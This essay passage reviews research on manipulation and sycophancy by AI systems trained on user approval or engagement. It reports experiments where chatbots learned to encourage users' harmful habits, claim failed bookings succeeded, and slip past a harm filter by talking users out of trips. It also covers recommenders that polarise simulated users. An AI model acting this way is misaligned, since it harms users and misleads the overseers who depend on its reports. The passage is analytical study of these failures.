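Kenton and colleagues' definition still overgenerates because it joins three causes with "or", each taken from a philosophical account that they found inadequate alone. The first account defines manipulation as bypassing someone's reason, but it isn't clear what counts as bypassing, and the account might cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. The second defines it as trickery that induces faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, which leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The third defines it as pressure, which leaves out some kinds of trickery. Combining the accounts fills these gaps but also keeps whatever each one wrongly includes. Kenton and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, the philosopher Anne Barnhill's requirement that the faulty mental state is typically not in the person's best interests.

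They acknowledge that their definition covers the smoking pictures even when these do people good. It also covers a story that plays on the emotions, a joke that works only if the listener briefly believes something false, and any entertainment with an unexpected plot twist. They suggest that the definition might exclude some of these cases if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment, but they still call the breadth a notable downside.

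Kenton and colleagues accept this breadth because of what they call a "safety/security mindset". They would rather know about all of these behaviours, including the beneficial ones, than miss some. Similarly, a security team might log every failed password attempt, although most come from people who have forgotten their passwords. Kenton and colleagues take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong, but they want to notice it so that someone can reduce it where appropriate. They also count white lies as deception, even when the lies help, because a system should usually be able to benefit people without them.

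There are more reasons for this approach than they give. Whether a message is harmless often depends on context that can't be detected by a monitor with access only to the message. For example, playing on someone's fears may be right if they are about to do something dangerous. Exempting the harmless cases in advance also requires a list of the harmful tactics, and a capable system may find one that isn't on the list. Carroll and colleagues' early draft raises the more exotic possibility that a system could influence a part of people's minds for which psychology has no concept yet. Mistakes also differ in seriousness, and Carroll and colleagues argue that failing to address behaviour that really does harm people's autonomy becomes more serious as the stakes rise and as the system gains more freedom to act.

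But Kenton and colleagues don't think a wider definition is always better. Earlier in the same paper, they raise an overgeneration objection themselves when they reject calling every unreliable signal deceptive because this covers "too large a space of behaviours" to be useful. They disagree with the critics about how many cases a definition can wrongly include before it stops being useful.

### Warning signs and verdicts

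The harm in calling all such systems manipulative depends on how the label is used. Mislabeling a system only wastes a reviewer's time if the label prompts a closer look, but if the label is treated as a verdict, a good AI tutor is withdrawn or retrained, or its provider is fined.

The bare incentive is also a poor warning sign of manipulation. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 systems are manipulative by a standard everyone accepts, and that an incentive test flags 980 systems, including all 50. The probability that a flagged system is manipulative is then 50/980, or about 5.1%, compared with 5% before the test. An inspector with time for only 100 systems would get almost no help from this test in choosing which to inspect. A stricter test that flagged 200 systems, including 45 of the 50, would raise the probability to 22.5%, but it would miss five manipulative systems.

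The incentive test is more useful for the 20 systems it doesn't flag. Changing people doesn't increase these systems' reward, so an inspector can skip them when looking for manipulation that the reward encourages. They could still manipulate people for other reasons, for instance because they imitate manipulative text.

Some of the trouble comes from switching between the two uses. Evans and Kasirzadeh say that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for a recommender to exploit user tampering, which makes it a warning sign. Yet they conclude that a media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning must be either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. They did find a recommender that learned to polarise simulated users, but their general conclusion rests on the claim that user tampering is almost unavoidably learnable. By their definition, an incentive to make people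 like basketball is enough to make tampering learnable.

Kenton and colleagues mean their definition as a warning sign, but "manipulative" is an accusation in ordinary speech, and readers will hear it as one. A neutral name such as "influence to review" would serve the purpose they describe. The warning could also become a penalty in training, because one remedy they discuss is to use people's feedback to penalise manipulative language. Raters who applied the definition as written would mark down jokes and stories too, and the system would learn to avoid them.

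### The same argument about animals

Biologists have had a version of this dispute, and Kenton and colleagues cite its early papers. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animal signals are better understood as manipulation than as information. On their view, a signal evolves because it gets other animals to behave in ways that benefit the signaller. The signaller need not intend this, because natural selection favours signals that work, much as training favours outputs that score well.

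One attraction of this approach was that biologists could do without intangible ideas such as meaning and message. *A primer on animal communication* (2013) explains that one can describe a signal entirely by what one animal does and how another responds, such as a flash of light and an answering flash. But such a description leaves out what the receiver learns, as the primer's example of rattlesnakes shows. Warm rattlesnakes rattle louder and faster than cold ones, and they are more dangerous to squirrels. A rattle that makes a squirrel back away may well serve the snake, but the squirrel also learns from it how dangerous the snake is.

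Six years later, in *Animal signals*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) gave the receiver a larger role by adding "mind-reading", their term for predicting what another animal will do from its behaviour. They thought that mind-reading often opens the way to manipulation, because an animal whose senses are tuned to another's behaviour can be influenced through that behaviour.

They also separated signals according to whether the two animals' interests conflict. As Noble summarises the argument in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, conflicting interests lead to an evolutionary arms race between manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers, in which signals take more and more effort to produce. Signals between animals with shared interests become quiet and take little effort, like "conspiratorial whispers". Manipulation was now something to expect under certain conditions,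 no longer a description of signalling in general.

Later theorists paid more attention to honesty. Amotz Zahavi argued that costly displays can keep signals honest, and many biologists came to accept that signals usually do reflect the signaller's quality. By one standard that Kenton and colleagues mention, a signal is reliable if receivers do better on average by taking it into account than by ignoring it. We would expect signals in nature to meet this standard, because if attending to a signal usually left animals worse off, selection would favour those that ignored it.

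This change shows in the definition of deception that Kenton and colleagues borrowed from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's 2005 book on animal signals. The definition has three conditions: a receiver registers a signal $Y$ and responds in a way that benefits the signaller, the response would be appropriate if $Y$ meant that $X$ was true, and $X$ is not true. The signaller must still benefit, as in the 1978 picture, but the falsehood separates deceptive signals from honest ones.

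This history gives some support to both sides. Treating all signals as manipulation was useful at first because it led biologists to ask why receivers tolerate it. But they needed further conditions to tell signals apart.

The comparison is less reassuring for people than for squirrels, however. Animals can evolve resistance as signals become more effective over generations, but a company can retrain a recommender many times within one user's life. The company also decides how closely the system's reward matches the user's interests. Rewarding an AI maths tutor for what its students learn largely aligns the two. If the company rewarded minutes of use instead, the tutor would earn less reward when a student mastered fractions quickly and left.

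## Do systems trained on approval or engagement act on the incentive?

An incentive to influence people is a property of a training setup. Experiments can help show whether, and how, the trained system acts on that incentive. If two systems have the same incentive but only one exploits people, the incentive alone is not enough to make a system manipulative.

### Two early simulations

The cleanest comparison keeps the reward fixed and changes only the training method. Krueger and colleagues did this in 2020 with a simple prediction problem. A program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict next time, although it reduces accuracy now. With ordinary training, the program did not exploit this loophole. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer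 loop that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Performance was measured the same way, but training could now produce programs that exploited the loophole heavily. Krueger and colleagues describe the outer loop as revealing an incentive that ordinary training had hidden.

In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained with the outer loop also shifted their users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the tiny tests but not in the news feed.

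Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's posts later, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender chose 30 posts for each user and used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

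With left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out which way they leaned. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, with the sides reversed. The centrist had no opposing side to react against and got posts that matched their existing tastes.

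Evans and Kasirzadeh test for exploitation by checking whether the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations could not change preferences. For the four partisan users, the answer is clear without a second training run. If a left-wing user's chances of clicking left-wing and right-wing posts stayed at 40% and 10%, showing a right-wing post would lose an expected 0.3 clicks and gain nothing, so a good learner would stop showing them. The test distinguishes preference changes that the policy depends on from those that are side effects, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from teaching, as the example of the queue of maths lectures showed.

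In the same simulation, a much simpler policy earned similar rewards by recommending posts at random for the first third of the simulation and then keeping to whichever source had done best so far. It polarised users only by accident, but repeated training runs kept producing the policy that polarised them systematically. Two policies can therefore face the same incentive and earn similar rewards even though only one of them depends on changing users.

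In both studies, the researchers built the means of influence into the simulation. Their results show that a learner can discover such a means, but not that real readers respond this way.

### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what would happen if a company trained a language-model chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users instead of judgements from paid raters. Repeatedly retraining on real users would have been very costly, and possibly unethical with topics such as drug use, so a second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from their point of view.

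The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. In each round it held many conversations, and the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. An algorithm called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons, then made replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The updated chatbot went into the next round. About 130,000 opening situations, spread over four settings, kept it from memorising answers.

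| Setting | What affected the ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Users wanted support for a harmful habit or plan, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool always failed, out of the user's sight, and users disliked hearing about errors | To claim success, or to talk users out of booking |
| Action advice | Users unsure about a harmful act had a good experience if they tried it, which raised later ratings | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
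| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The starting model had mostly behaved well, though it gave some bad advice about actions and often agreed with users' political views. Training also increased problematic behaviour in Gemma-2 models of three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers gave the simulated users reasons to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a tool never to work, or for harmful acts to reliably lead to better ratings. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The booking setting seems the most transferable of the four because it needs no unusual users. Anyone who can't see that the tool call failed could give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation.

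### Good advice for 98% of users

Users of a therapy chatbot probably wouldn't all reward encouragement, since many people who ask for help would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into a "gameable" group, from whom harmful replies could get good ratings, and a group who rated such replies poorly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

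So the same chatbot, trained once on one source of reward, exploited some users and helped the rest. Under the bare incentive definition, it has an incentive to influence both groups, because good advice also earns its rating by changing what someone thinks or feels. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish exploiting users from helping them, which is the difference that matters most to them.

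A defender of incentive-based definitions could reply that the incentives differed between the groups. One group gave its best ratings to encouragement and the other to good advice, and the chatbot's behaviour closely followed that difference. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it suggests that knowing which replies earn more, and from whom, predicts behaviour much better than knowing only that an incentive exists. But "gameable" means open to influence by *harmful* means, so to describe the groups at all, the researchers needed a prior judgement about harm that did not come from calculating rewards.

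The main criticism of the 2% result is that the researchers had told the chatbot whom to target, by giving it notes on each user's background that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. One critic proposed a more modest description of the finding, that models learn to manipulate users conditionally when "directly told if that user is easily manipulable".

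Micah Carroll, replying online, conceded that this was a poor design choice made early in the project. He argued that it probably made the result harder to get, since a safety-trained model is likely to be more careful with someone it has been told is gullible, and so should be slower to try harmful replies. The notes were also misleading in one way, because the "gullible" users rewarded only encouragement of the harmful habit and could not be persuaded to reward a difficult truth.

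Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were gameable, support part of this reply. In one, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned to exploit the "gullible" one. In another, the chatbot had no notes and the opening messages gave only faint clues. It struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but could do so in two. When the opening messages were identical, it could identify users only from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

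These figures leave some doubt about small minorities. With half the population gameable, about 79% of the harmful conversations in the last experiment would involve gameable users. If the chatbot kept the same two rates when only 2% were gameable, the share would be

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.75}{0.02 \times 0.75 + 0.98 \times 0.20} \approx 7\%.$$

Most of its harmful replies would then go to people who rate them badly, and training would presumably push it to hold back or to tell users apart better. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. The 2% finding therefore still rests on the version with informative notes. In a blog post of the same title, the team suggests that the number of gameable users in the training data may matter more than their share. If so, a very large service could have enough of them even if they were only a fraction of a per cent of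 its users.

### Trying to train the behaviour away

Williams and colleagues expected two precautions to help more than they did. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the chatbot scored better on public safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

The other precaution was to filter the conversations with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which vetoed those it judged harmful before they could serve as good examples. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In therapy talk, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of training it was vetoing almost all of them, but the chatbot still learned the harmful behaviour from the conversations that remained. Slightly encouraging replies still earned better ratings than neutral ones, and the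 blog post suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from this small difference to extreme encouragement.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot then learned to discourage users from taking the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The filter allowed this even though it had access to the failed tool call and was explicitly instructed to treat hiding errors from the user as deception. This gives some support to Kenton and colleagues' case for a wide definition, because a list of forbidden tactics that included lying would still have missed the new behaviour.

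Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users were gameable. Carroll later conceded that the paper was wrong to call one increase in sycophancy small. That increase was in a model trained entirely on gameable users, so the 2% result still stands. It is unsurprising, because the tests don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

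Williams and colleagues also asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely mentioned exploiting anyone without such an excuse. Written reasoning can differ from the process that produces an answer, so this doesn't settle whether the system had intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense of planning around an objective. But an auditor who looked only for openly hostile plans would miss most of the cases.

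Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when conversations ran for up to ten steps instead of one or two. This does not support the theoretical prediction, suggested by the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, that longer horizons can increase the reward for influencing users. They attribute the result to unstable training. The theorem is also about optimal policies, which their algorithm may not have come close to finding.

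### When the raters can check the answer

Studies with simulated users don't show whether approval training teaches models to mislead real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that it does. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of approval training.) People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The answers were to questions about long stories, from a reading test called QuALITY, or to programming problems. According to Wen and colleagues, RLHF made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks.

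Williams and colleagues cited this experiment as evidence from real people that supported their own simulations. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on it and found serious problems in its code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true to the text. After training, one model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

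Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could fit them, and had it reason step by step. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50% during training. In the corrected one, it rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too.

This was one of the paper's three setups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges. When they used the shortened stories again with the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, as they expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but not fully why the original model learned to be persuasive. Wen's team said it deliberately limited the reward model's information because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

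Still, the comparison bears directly on the overgeneration objection, because a definition based only on the incentive would have put the two versions in the same class. Both rewarded the model for answers that a model of human preferences rated highly, so both gave it an incentive to win approval. With the stories available, the best way to win approval was apparently to answer correctly, and approval training made the model more accurate.

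### When does approval training increase sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even when it is wrong or unwise. It is the best-studied candidate for a harmful effect of approval training. It fits the earlier example of the chatbot that earned good ratings with compliments, since agreement can put a user in a good mood whether or not it leaves them better informed.

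Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the optimisation step makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it with probability $p$ before optimisation. In an idealised version of RLHF, optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the optimisation pushes. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ the average over the correcting answers, and $Z$ the average over all of them. The probability of agreement then changes by

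$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Everything else in the formula is positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. When optimisation is weak, this happens if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough.

Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time, and all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another. If $\beta$ times the difference in reward is 1 in favour of agreement, the agreement rate rises to 54%. If it is 1 in favour of correction, the rate falls to 14%. Optimisation has little effect if the model rarely produces the answers the reward favours, so a model that agrees only 1% of the time rises to just 2.7% in the first case.

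The reward's leaning comes from the people who compare answers, though a simple majority preference for agreement doesn't settle its direction. Under the usual method of learning a reward from comparisons, the average *log-odds* matter. Suppose raters slightly prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, by 55% to 45%, but choose it only 1% of the time in the tenth pair, perhaps because it is dangerous. The average log-odds are

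$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.28,$$

so the reward favours correction, despite the preference for agreement in most pairs.

To test whether the approval signal from real reward models favours sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. Even so, the chatbot was more sycophantic overall after full reinforcement learning than before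 it.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that shares it. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits this conjecture, since the incentive to please existed before OpenAI added users' own ratings. The incident is better evidence than a simulation that this can happen in a widely used product, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the update was not a controlled experiment and the only inside account is OpenAI's.

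Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 54%, the required penalty equals the difference in reward and returns the rate to 30%. The correction does not remove any sycophancy that the model had before approval training.

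### Sycophancy that comes from somewhere else

Most of the sycophancy may already be present before approval training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models went through supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and then approval training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses just before and after approval training.

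| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging someone asking for advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2 points in four cases, fell by an average of 3.6 points in four others, and stayed the same in one. This is close to a null result for approval training as a whole, although OLMo 3 became somewhat more sycophantic on all three tests.

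Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in each of the three models that accompanies sycophantic answers. In all three models' preference data, the answers marked as better matched this pattern more closely, on average, than the rejected ones. At least by this measure, the data gave the models an incentive to be sycophantic, but two of the three mostly did not become more sycophantic.

OLMo 3's largest increase in sycophancy after fine-tuning came from a training stage that did not reward approval. The model sided with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after approval training and 93.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues don't explain the rise. An auditor who searched for sycophancy only where a system had an incentive to please people would have missed it.

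Other researchers attribute more of the sycophancy to approval training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew steadily with the number of comparisons in the training data, roughly in step with how well the model learned those comparisons. The effect reached its full size at about 75,000 comparisons. Removing more than 70% of the dataset would therefore not make the model less sycophantic, which suggests that no small set of bad examples is responsible. The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of this kind of training. Both findings can be true, since approval training could add a modest amount of sycophancy to a model that already has a lot, and that amount could still be hard to filter out.

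Some of the disagreement arises because "sycophancy" is used for different measurements. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) points out that a model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the model's initial confidence, measured as the gap in log-probability between its own answer and the suggested one. A model that gives its answer an 80% probability and the suggested answer 10% has a gap of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$, while one that gives them 50% and 30% has a gap of about 0.5. A suggestion that shifts the gap by 1 toward the suggested answer changes the second model's answer but not the first's. Counting changed answers would therefore make only the second model look sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both by the same amount.

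Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 versions of open models at different stages of training, using multiple-choice questions. They found two behaviours with different origins. Before any fine-tuning, every model deferred to claims in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and already deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable person. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, models that had only learned to continue text mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave in more often. If the user also named an alternative, most later versions abandoned answers they had been sure of about as readily as answers they had doubted, which looks more like compliance than like learning from evidence.

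Some of the later versions had learned only to imitate good answers and had not yet been through approval training. So, at least in these models, giving in to users doesn't require a reward for pleasing them. Deferring to professors is often sensible, and a text predictor can learn to do it without such a reward, from writing in which professors tend to be right.

A model trained by imitation may still pick up the effects of approval training done elsewhere. Yang and colleagues note that their three models learned to imitate answers written in sizeable part by stronger chatbots, which had themselves been through approval training. A small model could then acquire a habit of flattery that was rewarded only in another company's training, and examining the small model's own reward would not reveal where the habit came from.

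## Can harmful incentives be separated from harmless ones by their structure?

The maths tutor and the compulsive feed both have an incentive to change people, but they can treat people very differently. One response is to keep the incentive test but narrow it, for example to certain variables or to changes that a system makes on purpose. If this worked, the test would flag the feed but not the tutor, and an engineer could apply it by checking a system's diagram, without having to argue about secrecy or harm.

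### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues analyse a recommender that can get clicks by choosing posts that suit the user or by changing the user's opinions. They suggest basing its reward on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of on actual clicks. Posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinions. It keeps its incentive on predicted clicks, so it still has an incentive to find posts that the user would like.

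As a made-up example, suppose a user clicks on 30% of cooking posts and 20% of political posts, but seeing ten angry political posts would raise the political rate to 60%. On average, 100 cooking posts would get 30 clicks, while 100 political posts would get 56, with 2 from the first ten and 54 from the other ninety. A recommender rewarded for real clicks therefore shows political posts and makes the user angry. The new reward counts only 20 predicted clicks for politics, at the original 20% rate, so the recommender shows cooking posts.

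This works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click on. A model trained on the clicks of people who had already seen the angry posts would learn the 60% figure, and the reward would again favour politics. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

Evans and Kasirzadeh object that such a model goes out of date. Someone may become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed and start clicking on the few political posts that appear. A recommender using the old model would keep showing very few of them, serving that person poorly. Updating the model with recent clicks would address this, but it would also restore the path through the person, because the feed may have caused the change that those clicks reflect. To update the model safely, designers would have to distinguish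 changes the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which Evans and Kasirzadeh regard as an unsolved problem.

Predicted rewards also do badly on the two test cases. The earlier tutoring chatbot had an incentive to explain because students who understood gave it better ratings. A model of the student before the lesson would predict the same rating whatever the chatbot did, so the chatbot would have no incentive to explain anything. In the feed case, a user who already can't resist cliffhangers would have clicked on them on the first day, so the model predicts those clicks and the feed scores well by showing more cliffhangers. Predicted rewards remove the incentive to create a weakness but not the incentive to exploit one the user already has.

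### Marking some variables as delicate

The tutor fails this test because the new reward ignores every change in the student. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let designers choose which changes to ignore. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Their main example is a person's political beliefs. Designers would have trouble ranking these from best to worst, and it might be wrong of them to try. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want the system to have no incentive to control beliefs at all, rather than a reward for encouraging the right ones.

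Their method scores an action by the reward it would bring if it had its usual effects on everything except the delicate variables, which instead take the values they would have had under a default action. If $a$ is the action, $\bar a$ the default and $Z$ the delicate variables, the system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right].$$

The test for an instrumental control incentive compares an imagined reward of this kind with the real one. Farquhar and colleagues train the system on the imagined reward, so it gains nothing by changing $Z$.

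They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking it. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and score every action as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the robot takes the long way.

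If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. The method therefore differs from telling a system to keep the delicate variable constant or to avoid affecting it. The robot can respond to the person's position but has no incentive to use it as a means. The designers could have got the same good behaviour more simply by penalising pushing by 11, which would reduce the return from the violent route to −1. But they would have to name the bad act in advance and put a number on it, which is much harder for political beliefs.

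The method can separate the tutor from the flatterer. Take the earlier chatbot that can give a bare answer, explain or add a compliment, and that earns better ratings from students who understand or feel good. With a bare answer as the default, the scores depend on which variable the designers protect:

| Delicate variable | Bare answer | Explanation | Compliment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
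| Mood | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Understanding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the designers classify mood as delicate, the chatbot explains, as desired, but if they classify understanding as delicate instead, it flatters. The calculation works equally well in both cases, so the designers must already know that mood is the variable to protect.

### What path-specific objectives leave behind

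Even if the right variables are marked as delicate, a system may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if these variables are also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage them. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet.

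Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated news feed built by Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. They marked users' preferences as delicate, which removed the incentive to influence them. Preferences then drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but much of the drift remained because it had never depended on an incentive. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed people the same topics repeatedly.

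They did not mark users' loyalty (how often people return) as delicate, because they thought it fine for a service to build loyalty by being good. As they intended, their method did not appreciably affect how loyalty changed. But a feed could also change loyalty by driving away users who are hard to predict, as in Krueger and colleagues' example. An incentive that looks harmful can therefore survive if it works through a variable that the designers considered harmless.

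Whether real political beliefs are stable is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest they may be, because people already meet influences from many directions and can think critically about them. They also describe a way this could fail, in which the posts a particular user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise them. A feed would then show those posts even if it had no incentive to radicalise anyone.

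The score is also hard to calculate for effects over several steps, because experiments generally can't supply the necessary numbers as they can for a single step. Suppose a post leads someone to follow a new account, and the accounts they follow affect both their later opinions and their later clicks. To score the post, the designers need to know what the person would click on if they followed the new account but held the opinions they would have had otherwise. No user is in both conditions at once, so a larger experiment wouldn't help.

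A simulator can produce the number if its assumptions are right. Otherwise, designers have to approximate it by estimating how the delicate variable would change under a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how it changes by itself, or freezing it at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the predicted-click proposal effectively freezes the variable, which explains why the preference model becomes outdated.

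### Learning what someone wants without steering it

Some systems learn what to optimise while already acting on what they have learned. For example, an assistant might ask a student about their goals and then work towards whatever goals they give. It may then have an incentive to steer the student towards an easy goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out two conditions that would prevent this.

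In their running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and settles the matter by asking one parent. The child will earn a reward of 10 for following a banker's goal and 1 for following a doctor's, so banking is the easier goal to satisfy. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
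|---|---:|---:|---|
| The same answer, equally likely to be either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| "Banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not alter. This is true when the parents agree, because the child gets the same answer from either. A process is *unriggable* if no choice by the learner changes the goal it should expect to end up with. This is true when the parents' answers are independent, because the child can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask. That process is still influenceable, since the choice determines the career if the parents happen to disagree. The last case is riggable, because a child who knows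 the parents' views can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse the goal, so that it will aim for its opponent to win. A white win and a black win each still have a one-half probability of being the goal, so the process is unriggable. The program does best by reversing its goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

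A system trained with a riggable process may avoid asking what someone wants. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", and the trained program had this information. But until it asked, its training rules scored it on an even mixture of the banker and doctor goals. It went straight for the banker's money and scored a nominal 4.9, compared with the 0.9 available to a program that accepted the doctor goal. Judged by the doctor goal alone, going for the money scored −0.1. An assistant trained this way could score well by never asking a question whose answer would make its job harder.

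Their remedy is to base the goal on what would have happened without the system. An instruction to maximise whatever reward someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour is riggable, because the system can write the note itself. Forging a note achieves nothing if the instruction instead refers to the reward someone *would have* written had nobody switched the system on.

This test handles the maths tutor better than predicted clicks do, because it separates influence on a student's goal from influence that serves the goal. The student's wish to pass an exam can be held fixed while the tutor changes any number of the student's beliefs about fractions.

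But it doesn't catch a feed that earns its reward from minutes watched, because the feed's goal is fixed and it has no learning process to rig. Evans and Kasirzadeh make a similar point about recommenders. The reward is an explicit rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the user is part of the environment the rule applies to. Making a user more excitable brings in more clicks without changing the rule. They conclude that remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward do not transfer easily to systems that tamper with their users.

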